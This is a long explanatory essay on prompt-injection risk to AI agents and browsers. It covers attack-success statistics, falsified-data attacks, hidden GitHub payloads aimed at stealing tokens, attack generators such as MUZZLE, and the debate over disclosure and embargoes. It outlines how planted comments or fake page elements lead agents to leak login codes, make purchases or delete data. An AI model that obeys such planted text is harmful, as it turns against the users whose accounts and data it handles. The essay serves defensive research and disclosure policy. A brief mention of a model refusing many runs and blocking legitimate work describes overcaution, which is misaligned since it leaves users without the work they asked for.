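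The invented exposure rate matters even more. If poisoned results reached one query in a hundred, the 246 would become 2,460. No defence in the table changes a success rate by nearly that much.

Besides guaranteeing placement, SearchGEO relies on saved search results, which don't capture changes in live rankings, search engines' preference for fresh pages, or competition from other marketers. For about 30 per cent of the saved clean results, the agents could read only a snippet because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked the full page. Chen and colleagues say readers should treat their figures as estimates from a controlled environment, not as predictions of attack rates on the live web.

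### Repeated attempts

A small success rate can still produce a large risk if the attack has many chances to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here (1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *p*) raised to the power *k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. In the example with the defensive prompt, each query has a 0.0246 per cent chance of producing a bad recommendation, so someone who sends 1,000 queries would have a 21.8 per cent chance of receiving at least one.

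Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds for the next, but attempts often aren't independent. A person who asks ten questions about kettles may get the same poisoned pages ten times, while someone who asks about gardening may never get any. The average number of bad recommendations stays the same, but fewer people receive them.

Developers' own tests show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July system card for Opus 5. The table compares the reported rates with those the formula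 predicts from a single attempt.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Extra attempts help only on tasks where the outcome is uncertain. If an attack always succeeds on two of 100 tasks and never on the other 98, a single attempt on a random task has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one of fifteen attempts on that task succeeds is also 2 per cent, but the formula predicts 26 per cent.

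The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success can rise with each try. For a real system, it's therefore better to measure the success rate over many attempts than to calculate it from the rate for a single attempt.

### What attacker do the developers assume?

The Opus 5 figures come from a Gray Swan test of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded within that limit 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model in the test from outside Anthropic.

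An attacker who can't see how a stranger's agent responds can still practise on a publicly available model and then post only the version that worked. For this attacker, the success rate within 15 attempts is a better guide than the rate for a single attempt.

In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic assumed a more persistent attacker who adapts and has 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against the model alone and 1.4 per cent of the time with improved safeguards. These figures are the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with the Gray Swan figures.

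No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios of the later browser test of Opus 5, but that doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would produce no successful attacks in about one such test in twenty. Real attackers also look for the scenarios that a test missed.

An agent's setting can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

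Anthropic has released newer models since these tests, including Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol", but the comparison doesn't include a rate, so it can't be used to calculate residual risk. Google has also replaced Gemini 3 Pro, one of the rivals in the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports attack success rates as high as 92 per cent for some of the rivals in that test.

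### Falsified data

Even if attacks that plant instructions rarely succeed against an agent, attacks that contain no instructions may still work. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a way to make an agent mistake an attacker's text for trustworthy data.

When an agent reads an email, the mail software supplies some of the data, such as the sender's address, and the sender supplies the rest. The agent relies on the software's data to judge the sender's. In agent data injection, the attacker writes a message that imitates the format of the software's records. The model's input then appears to include a second email from a trusted colleague, although the software recorded only the attacker's email.

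In one attack on browser agents, a product review imitated the entry for a "Read More" button but used the identifying number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to read more reviews would buy the product instead. Choi and colleagues class this kind of attack as a form of indirect prompt injection, but it works more like evidence poisoning, because the agent continues with its user's task using false data. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome and two other agents. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives buttons random identifiers that are hard for an attacker to guess.

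Choi and colleagues otherwise use an ordinary threat model. The attacker can post reviews or send emails but cannot change the agent or its instructions. The attacker must also know the format of the agent's data. Choi and colleagues recovered this format for real agents by methods such as reading open-source code and watching the agents run.

They compared 108 attacks of this kind with 935 planted instructions, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. The instructions succeeded in at most 0.7 per cent of cases under any defence, and in only 0.2 per cent with no added defence at all. The falsified data succeeded in 49.1 per cent of cases with no added defence. The other results show how much each kind of protection helped:

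- A filter that scans incoming text for injected commands flagged 326 of the 935 instructions and none of the 108 data attacks, which succeeded in 50.0 per cent of cases.
- A second model that checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request left the rate at 45.4 per cent. The actions did fit the request, and only the data was wrong.
- A system of rules about what the agent may do reduced the rate to 22.2 per cent.
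- Random labels on the data fields reduced it to 28.7 per cent, and the agent still completed 83.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent before.
- The strictest version of CaMeL, the design that tracks the origin of every piece of data, stopped every attack. However, the agent then completed only 36.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

Someone who tested these defences only with planted instructions would have concluded that almost no risk remained, because the tests didn't include falsified data. This could happen even if no one chose to leave it out.

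A model's resistance to planted instructions doesn't seem to carry over to falsified data. In a separate test on data in a common format, the attack succeeded in 34.3 per cent of cases on Claude Opus 4.5 and 31.3 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. That gap is too small to rank the two models, although Opus 4.5 had been clearly better at resisting instructions. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better against falsified data, but their scores on planted instructions can't be used to tell whether they do.

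### What a usable residual-risk statement contains

Each code that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues captured shows that a model put a user's request above its standing instructions at least once. They say this doesn't show that the model would leak secrets consistently, or that it would reveal sensitive information with a recognisable meaning. They also don't consider a model proven safe because it kept the code secret, and they list 50 such models as still pending.

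A statement of residual risk needs the same care, and enough detail for a reader to redo the calculation for their own system:

- the attacker, including the number of attempts, what the attacker learns from each one, and the excluded capabilities
- the system, including the version of the model, the program around it, the defences and the date of the test
- the success rate with the defences on, given separately for each kind of attack so that the average doesn't hide the strongest
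- the exposure rate, with its source, or a clear label if someone has assumed it
- partial effects that the main measure doesn't count, such as silent shifts
- the cost of the defences in ordinary tasks that the agent no longer completes
- the kinds of attack that nobody tested
- the controls that limit the damage when an attack succeeds

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that a person approve every payment, data export and destructive operation, and that ordinary program code check each of the agent's actions against what the user has authorised.

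For the shopping assistant, the statement might read as follows:

> We rely on SearchGEO's 2026 tests of Gemini 3 Flash with a defensive prompt. An attacker who placed three linked pages in the search results got the model to recommend their product on 30 of 44 questions. The attacker did not adapt to the prompt. We do not know how often our users meet such pages. If they meet them in one query in a thousand, we expect up to about 680 bad recommendations per million queries, plus some answers that lean towards the attacker's product. Nobody has tested this setup against falsified data or an attacker who knows our instructions. The assistant cannot buy anything without the user's approval.

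## The case for releasing working attacks

The company with the shopping assistant had to use figures from tests of a similar agent. To measure the risk in its own product, it would need working attacks to test the product with. Some researchers give this as their main reason for publishing such attacks. They add that simple attacks are already public, that secrecy protects weak products, and that nobody can compare rival defences without a shared test. The release from Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 study of GitHub is the easiest to defend, because every attack in it was already public.

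### What people hide for AI agents on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo studied how often people on GitHub hide text for AI agents, and why. They collected every public issue (a bug report or request) and pull request (a proposed change to the code) created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They took about 48 million more, including comments, from an archive. They also scanned the README files (which describe a project to visitors) of the two million most popular projects.

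Their detector looks for text that GitHub doesn't display, whatever the text says. They first searched a month of data for suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, such as ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection.

About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141, and 7,890 of those held only wording that GitHub had copied from a project's own template. Reviewers read the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281 that really did address AI agents:

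- 1,519 were notes from a project to its own agents, for example to stop two of them taking the same task
- 374 steered what an agent writes, such as the language of its reviews
- 345 restricted agents, asked them to identify themselves or set traps for them
- 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items

Four README files also contained attacks.

Nakibly and Babo define an attack as an attempt to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Of the 43 attacks, nineteen were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, sixteen to make the agent do a job for the attacker, and eight to forge the agent's verdict on a report or a proposed change. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them must have read the project's configuration first. Some of the 43 may be researchers' own probes, since six sent data to services that security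 researchers favour.

### Releasing the payloads as found

Nakibly and Babo published the hidden text from every finding, including the live attack payloads. They removed usernames, replaced credentials with placeholders, and warned people never to give the payloads to an agent that can act. They write that withholding the payloads "would prevent agent developers from testing their systems against real-world inputs".

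Their replay of the 43 attacks shows what a developer could learn from such a test. They gave each of five models the item containing the hidden text, a job like the targeted agent's, and mock tools that recorded commands without running them. They repeated each run without the hidden text, and counted an attack as successful only if the hidden text had caused the action. The one model that complied, gpt-5.6-luna, followed the hidden text in four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict but only four of the nineteen attempts to steal secrets. A project that uses a small, fast model to sort bug reports could conclude that the model's verdict should never be enough to approve anything.

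The replay also showed the drawbacks of some protections. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs, which blocked the attacks but also the legitimate work. Removing hidden comments stopped every attack, but it would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

Researchers can use real attacks to correct their guesses about what attackers do. Invisible characters feature prominently in published demonstrations. The study looked for four hiding techniques in the README files. Of the 107 projects with text for AI agents, 105 hid it in ordinary comments and only one used invisible characters. A developer who tested only against the demonstrations would have prepared for a rare technique.

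As for the risk, the attacks were already easy to reach before the study appeared. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in reports that maintainers had closed. Only one of the targeted projects had deleted an attack. Simple attacks also appear outside GitHub. Google scanned an archive of the public web and found mostly experiments and pranks, without the advanced techniques of recent research.

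The paper omits usernames, but it lists each attack by project and item number, so anyone can open one that is still online and see who posted it. Nakibly and Babo accept that naming the targeted projects could draw attention to vulnerable ones, but say that public research had already covered most of these projects' agents. Their ethics statement doesn't mention warning the projects.

### Found attacks and new attacks

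Publishing an attack that is already in circulation can still add danger, though less than publishing a new one. An attacker who wanted these 43 attacks would have had to search about 143 million items for text that GitHub doesn't show. The published collection saves that work, and the replay indicates which kinds of attack might work against which model. Attackers probably gain little from this collection, because four of the five models resisted every attack.

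Researchers with a new attack may be the only people who know about it, so they can't say that attackers already have it. They have to argue that publication will do more good than harm. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) recognise in *MUZZLE* that their work could help attackers, but believe "the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks" because companies are deploying web agents so quickly.

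MUZZLE is a program that generates prompt injections for browser agents. It records an agent doing an ordinary task and ranks the parts of each page that could carry an attack. Language models then write and revise an instruction for the most promising location. The agent repeats the task with the instruction on the page, and another model judges whether the attack worked. If it failed, MUZZLE tries a different instruction or location. One representative successful run took about 15 minutes.

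Syros and colleagues ran their experiments in a sandbox called The Zoo, which imitates a set of connected websites. The current version of their paper reports 44 attacks on four web applications, up from 37 in an earlier version. In three of the attacks, text on one site led the agent to do damage on another. For example, a reply on a classified-ads site made an agent log in to a separate database program and delete a table of orders.

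The sandbox prevented harm during the research, but it doesn't limit what other people do afterwards. Syros and colleagues published MUZZLE's code and their evaluation scripts. In their threat model, an attacker develops an attack on a local copy of an agent, then posts it on a real site from an ordinary user account. MUZZLE automates much of the development step. The 44 attacks are probably less dangerous than the program, because the agents they targeted ran on older models such as GPT-4o and had no dedicated defences against prompt injection.

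### Fixed payloads and generators

The GitHub collection consists of fixed payloads, while MUZZLE generates attacks and can adapt to each new target. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A published payload therefore tends to become less useful to attackers as developers release new models, but a generator stays useful for longer.

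Syros and colleagues compared MUZZLE's payloads with a fixed template from an earlier benchmark. MUZZLE's payloads succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and the template in six. The researchers chose goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack, so the comparison favours MUZZLE.

A generator can also become stronger without any further publication. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built one in which 16 language-model agents search for attacks in parallel and share notes. They tested it on Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with the safeguards outside the model turned off. Attacking agents running on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in almost none of the scenarios within 150 tries, while those running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 within 150 tries and 34 within 320. The attacks only had to make the model use an irrelevant tool, which may be easier than making it do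 something obviously harmful.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) published an attack generator that they expect to become more effective as the model behind it improves. Anyone who has downloaded such a generator can try to upgrade it by connecting a newer model.

### Why defenders need attacks that adapt

Supporters of release reply that defenders need attack generators for the same reason attackers want them. One such generator, AutoDojo, plants an attack, then has a language model write a better one based only on whether the last one worked. It does this for six rounds. Ma and colleagues used it to test several filters that screen incoming text for injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

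| Filter | Fixed attack | AutoDojo's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

A customer who saw only the results for the fixed attack would choose PIGuard, which did worse than ProtectAI once the attacks adapted. Ma and colleagues call a low success rate for fixed attacks "cheaply earned". PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed so much harmless text that the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by a quarter to a half. CaMeL again gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most.

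Ma and colleagues released a library of ready-made injections, the generator, and labels that show how much of each task the user left to the content the agent reads. The labels expose a weakness that an average success rate would hide. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user had spelled out the whole task, and in 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained.

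Other researchers have found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In tests on one small model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

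Training on a fixed set of attacks causes a related problem. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to such a set, learning to resist its patterns but staying vulnerable to others. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a range of defending models, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues later tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, its attacks succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time.

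The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-Red as an internal model, so other companies can't count on using it to test their own agents. Few could afford to build an equivalent, because training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. If nobody published attack generators, smaller developers would have to rely on large developers' figures.

Those figures can leave out a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in the Gray Swan test, which gave attackers up to 15 attempts. OpenAI's figure is an average across attempts in a different test, so the two results are compatible, but a customer who had seen only OpenAI's figure would probably underestimate the risk.

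Keeping vulnerabilities private can also leave users exposed. Syros and colleagues told the makers of two agent programs, BrowserUse and Agent-E, about the attacks that MUZZLE had found. By 16 June 2026, neither had replied or fixed the vulnerabilities. If the researchers had waited for a fix before publishing, users of both programs would have had no warning.

### Shared tests and who can use them

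Kurakin and colleagues found it hard to compare their generator with earlier ones because most researchers don't share their code for fear of misuse. They call an attack from the toolkit Prompt Siren the only open, reproducible one that adapts, overlooking AutoDojo and MUZZLE. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, Prompt Siren's attack succeeded in two of 80 scenarios, while their generator succeeded in six with 25 tries each. Openness alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because a developer whose agent survives a weak attack learns little about how it would handle stronger ones.

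Some projects now provide shared tools for these comparisons. *PIArena* (2026) offers a platform for combining different attacks, defences and benchmarks, and reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on another. *GitInject* (2026) tests agents in real GitHub workflows, using temporary repositories so that the attacks don't affect anyone else's project.

Software security offers a precedent for sharing working attacks. Gadyatskaya, of Leiden University, notes that security professionals widely share exploits for known flaws to learn from each other and to test systems. Some of these exploits are malicious and attack the analyst who runs them. A public collection of prompt injections carries a similar risk, because an agent asked to summarise the collection will read the payloads.

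Defenders can also get access to attacks without a full public release. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers published the test environment, so that anyone can try their own attacks in it, but gave the full set of attacks only to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models. Those attacks are of little use for either attacking or testing closed models.

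## The case for notifying vendors first

Syros and colleagues told the makers of BrowserUse and Agent-E about MUZZLE's attacks, got no reply, and published anyway. Researchers in other areas of software security often face the same choice, and many follow the custom of coordinated disclosure. Its supporters want researchers to do the same with attacks on AI agents.

### From private report to publication

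In coordinated disclosure, the researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor and usually names the date on which the details will become public. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and decides whether to fix it. If it decides to, it builds a fix and delivers it to users, and the researcher may check that the fix works. The details are published after these steps.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known policies of notifying vendors first. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that the team logs each report in a tracker that only its members can read, then later makes the entry public. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team reasons that a vendor who won't issue a patch is treating the flaw as an ordinary bug, and people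 can discuss ordinary bugs freely. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days before the details become public.

The customary 90-day disclosure deadline began as a compromise. When Google extended Project Zero's deadline to the rest of the company in 2015, it compared three existing policies. CERT, a centre that coordinates security reports, allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Google called its choice "middle-of-the-road". It also had some evidence that vendors could meet the deadline. Vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs by then, 85 per cent of them within 90 days. That figure leaves out any bugs still unfixed, so it probably slightly overstates how often vendors met the deadline.

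In 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days after a fix to give users time to install it. Willis (2021) called this a slight step back for the rapid release of technical details and said the team intended to shorten the 90 days soon, but this took until November 2026. Project Zero ended the extra 30 days because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

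In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports to others from January 2027. So researchers who study web poisoning have adopted the 90-day window just as the organisations that made it standard are giving it up.

### What the deadline achieves

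The simplest argument for telling vendors first is that it gives them a head start on attackers. If a researcher publishes a working attack on a browser agent, anyone can use it immediately, and the agent's users can do little except stop using it. A private report lets the vendor fix the flaw while few people know about it.

The deadline exists because vendors tend to be slow when they choose the publication date. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers had let vendors set the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor has little reason to hurry if it believes only the researcher knows about the flaw, but attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own.

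Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of the 1,927 flaws it reported on time and another 238 in a two-week grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, or 3.1 per cent, without a fix. One vendor responded 40 per cent faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

Google Project Zero compiled these figures about its own policy, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline in the same years. Google's name also gives the team influence. An academic group that sends a report to a small open-source project has much less, as Syros and colleagues found.

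Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm, but this argument applies poorly to web poisoning. Its reports usually describe one flaw in a chain, so turning a report into an attack would take a lot of skilled work. Anyone capable of that work could probably find another flaw. The team adds that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design flaws and logic errors, which take little extra work to exploit. An injection written in plain English takes almost no extra work to reuse, so a vendor's missed deadline could be more dangerous for users of an AI agent than for users of ordinary software.

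### How three recent studies applied it

Three groups that published in autumn 2026 followed coordinated disclosure in different ways. Zendel and colleagues studied the fake safety complaints that steer an agent's recommendations. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied planted instructions that stay dormant until a later event. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that a program that checks an agent's action can read it differently from the program that then carries it out.

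| Study | Notified before publication | Published at once | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendel and colleagues | The providers of all six models, four browser-agent vendors and two detector vendors | Findings, one shortened example of each kind of attack, the full defence | Full payload set, templates and test pages, for at least 90 days and then available only on request |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Some vendors at most, with notification still under way | Findings and overall success rates | Dataset, generator and product-specific details, until every affected vendor has had notice and time to fix |
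| Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz | Eight projects, in nine private reports | Findings, most of the test tools, the defence | Names and versions of components with open reports, and the inputs that affect them |

Zendel and colleagues sent their defence with every notice, so each vendor could use it that day. The defence is a single instruction for the agent to find independent support for a safety complaint before ruling out a business. In tests on three models, it reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4 to 3.6 per cent. The researchers also extend the embargo for any vendor still working on a fix.

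Their embargo covers the attack materials but not the finding, which is already public. This limits its effect, because the attack consists of ordinary-looking reviews, and someone who has read the paper could write new ones without seeing the embargoed ones. The embargo does stop people from copying reviews that the researchers have already tested on six models.

Szczepaniak and colleagues published before they had finished telling vendors. Their paper names nine products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and reports that the attack succeeded in 43 to 83 per cent of trials on them, though it includes no working payload against a named product. A vendor not yet notified could have learned of the problem from the paper, at the same time as any attacker. The paper also describes how the generator works, although only vetted researchers can get the generator, on request.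 Withholding the payloads reduces the harm of publishing early, but the vendors still lost the head start that coordinated disclosure is supposed to give them.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz came closest to the usual procedure. They reported each flaw as soon as they had confirmed it. While a report is open, they refer to the affected component by a letter, such as "SDK R", and leave its inputs out of the public test tools. A later version will restore those inputs. They acknowledge that a reader who knows a component well may still recognise it from the description.

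They also explain why they did not report one flaw, in vLLM, a program for running language models. To exploit it, an attacker would need the model to produce a kind of output that the researchers never observed in their tests, or would have to insert that output on its way from the model. An attacker who could insert it would already control what the agent does. The researchers published this reasoning, so readers can judge it, but the vLLM developers had no chance to dispute it before publication.

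It probably helped that these flaws were in ordinary program code. A maintainer can change how a program reads its input, then check the fix with a test that gives the same result every time. Fixes to AI agents are rarely this easy to make and test, as one product's history shows.

### Brave's reports on Comet

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and act on them. In July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found a flaw in Comet, which they describe in *Agentic Browser Security*. An attacker could post a Reddit comment that took control of the assistant when a user asked it to summarize the page. In a demonstration, the assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code, then posted both in a reply, where the attacker could read them and use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

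Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own assistant, so their employer had a commercial interest in the story. They published this timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes an initial fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
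| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | In Brave's final test, the flaw appears to be gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes the details |
| After publication | Brave finds that this kind of attack still works and reports it again |

Perplexity's initial fix took two days, and Brave found a gap in it a day later. The later fix apparently stopped the attack Brave had demonstrated but not every similar attack. Brave published in good faith 26 days after its report, and only then learned that Comet's users were still exposed. A 90-day embargo would have lasted until 23 October.

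It's unclear how much the extra time would have helped. On 1 October Brave reported another way to attack the same assistant, using barely visible text in screenshots. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, say they told Perplexity the next day that they would publish, and they published the findings on 21 October. That day they also disclosed a flaw in the Fellou browser, 62 days after reporting it. Their timelines record no fix for either flaw. They concluded that the problem was "systemic" to AI browsers.

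### When is a flaw fixed?

Brave's next case went better, but only narrowly. Brave reported a flaw in Opera Neon, another AI browser, on 14 October 2025 and planned to publish a week later. Opera says the system for handling reports rejected this one because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and Opera's staff didn't notice it until 20 October, the day before the planned publication. Opera asked for a delay, and Brave agreed. Opera fixed the flaw less than eleven hours after finding the report. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that the flaw appeared to be patched when they retested it.

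A vendor's acknowledgement of a report therefore matters as much as the length of the embargo. The embargo began when Brave sent its report, but Opera didn't start working on a fix until six days later. Anthropic's new policy allows for such delays. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company will aim to contact an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days.

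Opera's account also helps to explain why researchers write that a flaw "appears" to be patched. Its staff could reproduce the attack only 10 per cent of the time, because a language model can respond differently to the same page. Suppose that a vendor changes something that has no effect on such an attack. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* retests all fail anyway is

0.9^*n*

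An attack that still succeeds 10 per cent of the time has about a 35 per cent chance of failing ten retests in a row. A researcher would need 29 consecutive failures to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the vendor's change had lowered the success rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the researcher would need 299 consecutive failures to rule out the remaining weakness with the same confidence. Even then, the retests would cover only one wording of the attack.

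### What an embargo assumes

An embargo makes the most sense when someone can produce a complete fix, that person is easy to identify, and the flaw will stay secret in the meantime. All three conditions are less likely to hold for web poisoning.

Opera (2025) says the risk of prompt injection in its browser "cannot be entirely reduced to zero", and the risk left after a fix can be large. If a vendor lowers an attack's success rate or blocks one route, researchers have to decide whether that counts as a fix. Project Zero has trouble with this even with ordinary software. Silvanovich writes that the team now handles so many reports that it is becoming unmanageable to agree with vendors on whether each bug is fixed. Under the new policy, the team avoids the question by publishing on a set date whether or not the bug is fixed.

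Finding the right owner is often hard too, because an agent usually combines parts from several companies. CyberInsider's *Firefox AI chatbot feature exposed users to email theft risk* describes a flaw that Florian Port of the security firm ERNW found in October 2025 and made public in June 2026. When a user asked for a summary, Firefox combined text from the webpage with its own instructions and sent both to the user's chosen chatbot, which could come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral or Microsoft. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, added protections, but the researchers said the underlying problem went beyond Firefox. Mozilla could change what its browser sent, but not how another company's chatbot would respond.

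Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found a similar difficulty in ordinary code. Each program in their study behaved as documented, and the danger came only from combining programs that read the same text differently. When the developers of one toolkit replaced a component to fix such a mismatch, the replacement introduced another mismatch. A maintainer who receives a report of such a problem can reasonably answer that the other program should change.

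Deciding whom to notify is harder when a whole class of products shares a weakness. In the browser test by Zendel and colleagues, Perplexity's Comet picked the attacker's business in 60 per cent of 20 trials. Brave's assistant picked it in every trial, although Brave had spent months reporting such weaknesses to other companies. Telling only Perplexity would have left users of the other three browsers unprotected.

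Notifying every affected vendor also has drawbacks. Google Project Zero does not share reports with affected third parties by default, because it has seen shared embargoes raise the risk of leaks, slow patch releases and use inconsistent criteria for who is included. Embargoes involving several manufacturers can also be long. Project Zero extended its usual deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws. Only a few companies design processors, but anyone can build an agent on an open model, so no researcher could notify all of those developers. The ones left out would learn of the attack only when it became public.

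The weakest assumption in this case is that the attack will stay secret. Greshake and colleagues publicly described indirect prompt injection in 2023, so an embargo can protect only a particular way of using it against a particular product. Those details may not stay private for long either. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic has found that different people are increasingly likely to discover the same flaw, because if one model can find a bug, another probably can too. Injections are even easier for attackers to find, since a successful attack on one AI browser suggests what to try on the next.

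All of this favours a short embargo over a long one. The known cases suggest that an attentive vendor can respond quickly, partly because it runs the affected system itself. Opera needed less than a day, and Perplexity made its initial change in two days. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a flaw in its Tabstack service that Brave reported on 13 May 2026. Mozilla confirmed the flaw the next day and deployed a fix on 1 June, 19 days after the report, which Brave then verified. These few cases come from companies with security staff, and they don't show that every vendor could meet a 30-day deadline.

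Security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro, warns that short deadlines will make software maintainers "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change to its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones. The team responded by phasing in its 30-day limit over more than a year. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable with the vendor when a flaw requires changes to a shared technical specification. Many weaknesses in AI agents resemble such flaws more than ordinary bugs, since no vendor can remove them alone.

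### What a fix to one product can prevent

Supporters of coordinated disclosure can accept most of these objections and still defend an embargo, because a vendor can prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection without eliminating it. The Comet attack worked only because the assistant obeyed the comment and could also open the user's email, read a login code and post it on Reddit. If Perplexity had blocked any one of those three actions, the attacker would not have received the code, even if the comment still fooled the model.

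Chaikin and Sahib suggest several changes of this kind. The browser could ask the user to confirm before it sends an email, and it could keep agent features separate from ordinary browsing, so that a request for a summary never gives the assistant access to a bank or email account. It could also check each action the model proposes against the user's request. Most of these protections limit what a fooled model can do, so a vendor can add them without waiting for a better model.

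These changes also give researchers something more definite to test. They can check whether Comet can still open an email account while summarizing a page, whereas they can't establish that it will never follow instructions in a stranger's comment. If a rule in ordinary program code blocks that access, the result doesn't depend on how the model responds, and a few retests may be enough. An embargo that ends when such a rule is in place has a clear purpose, and the researcher can publish the general weakness in the meantime without naming the product.

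Asking for confirmation protects users only from the actions it covers. Opera says its browser generally asks before steps such as completing a purchase or downloading a file. Brave's attack instead took an email address from the user's Opera account page and sent it to another site. Opera rated the flaw as low-risk, partly because of the browser's existing protections, but it still needed a fix.

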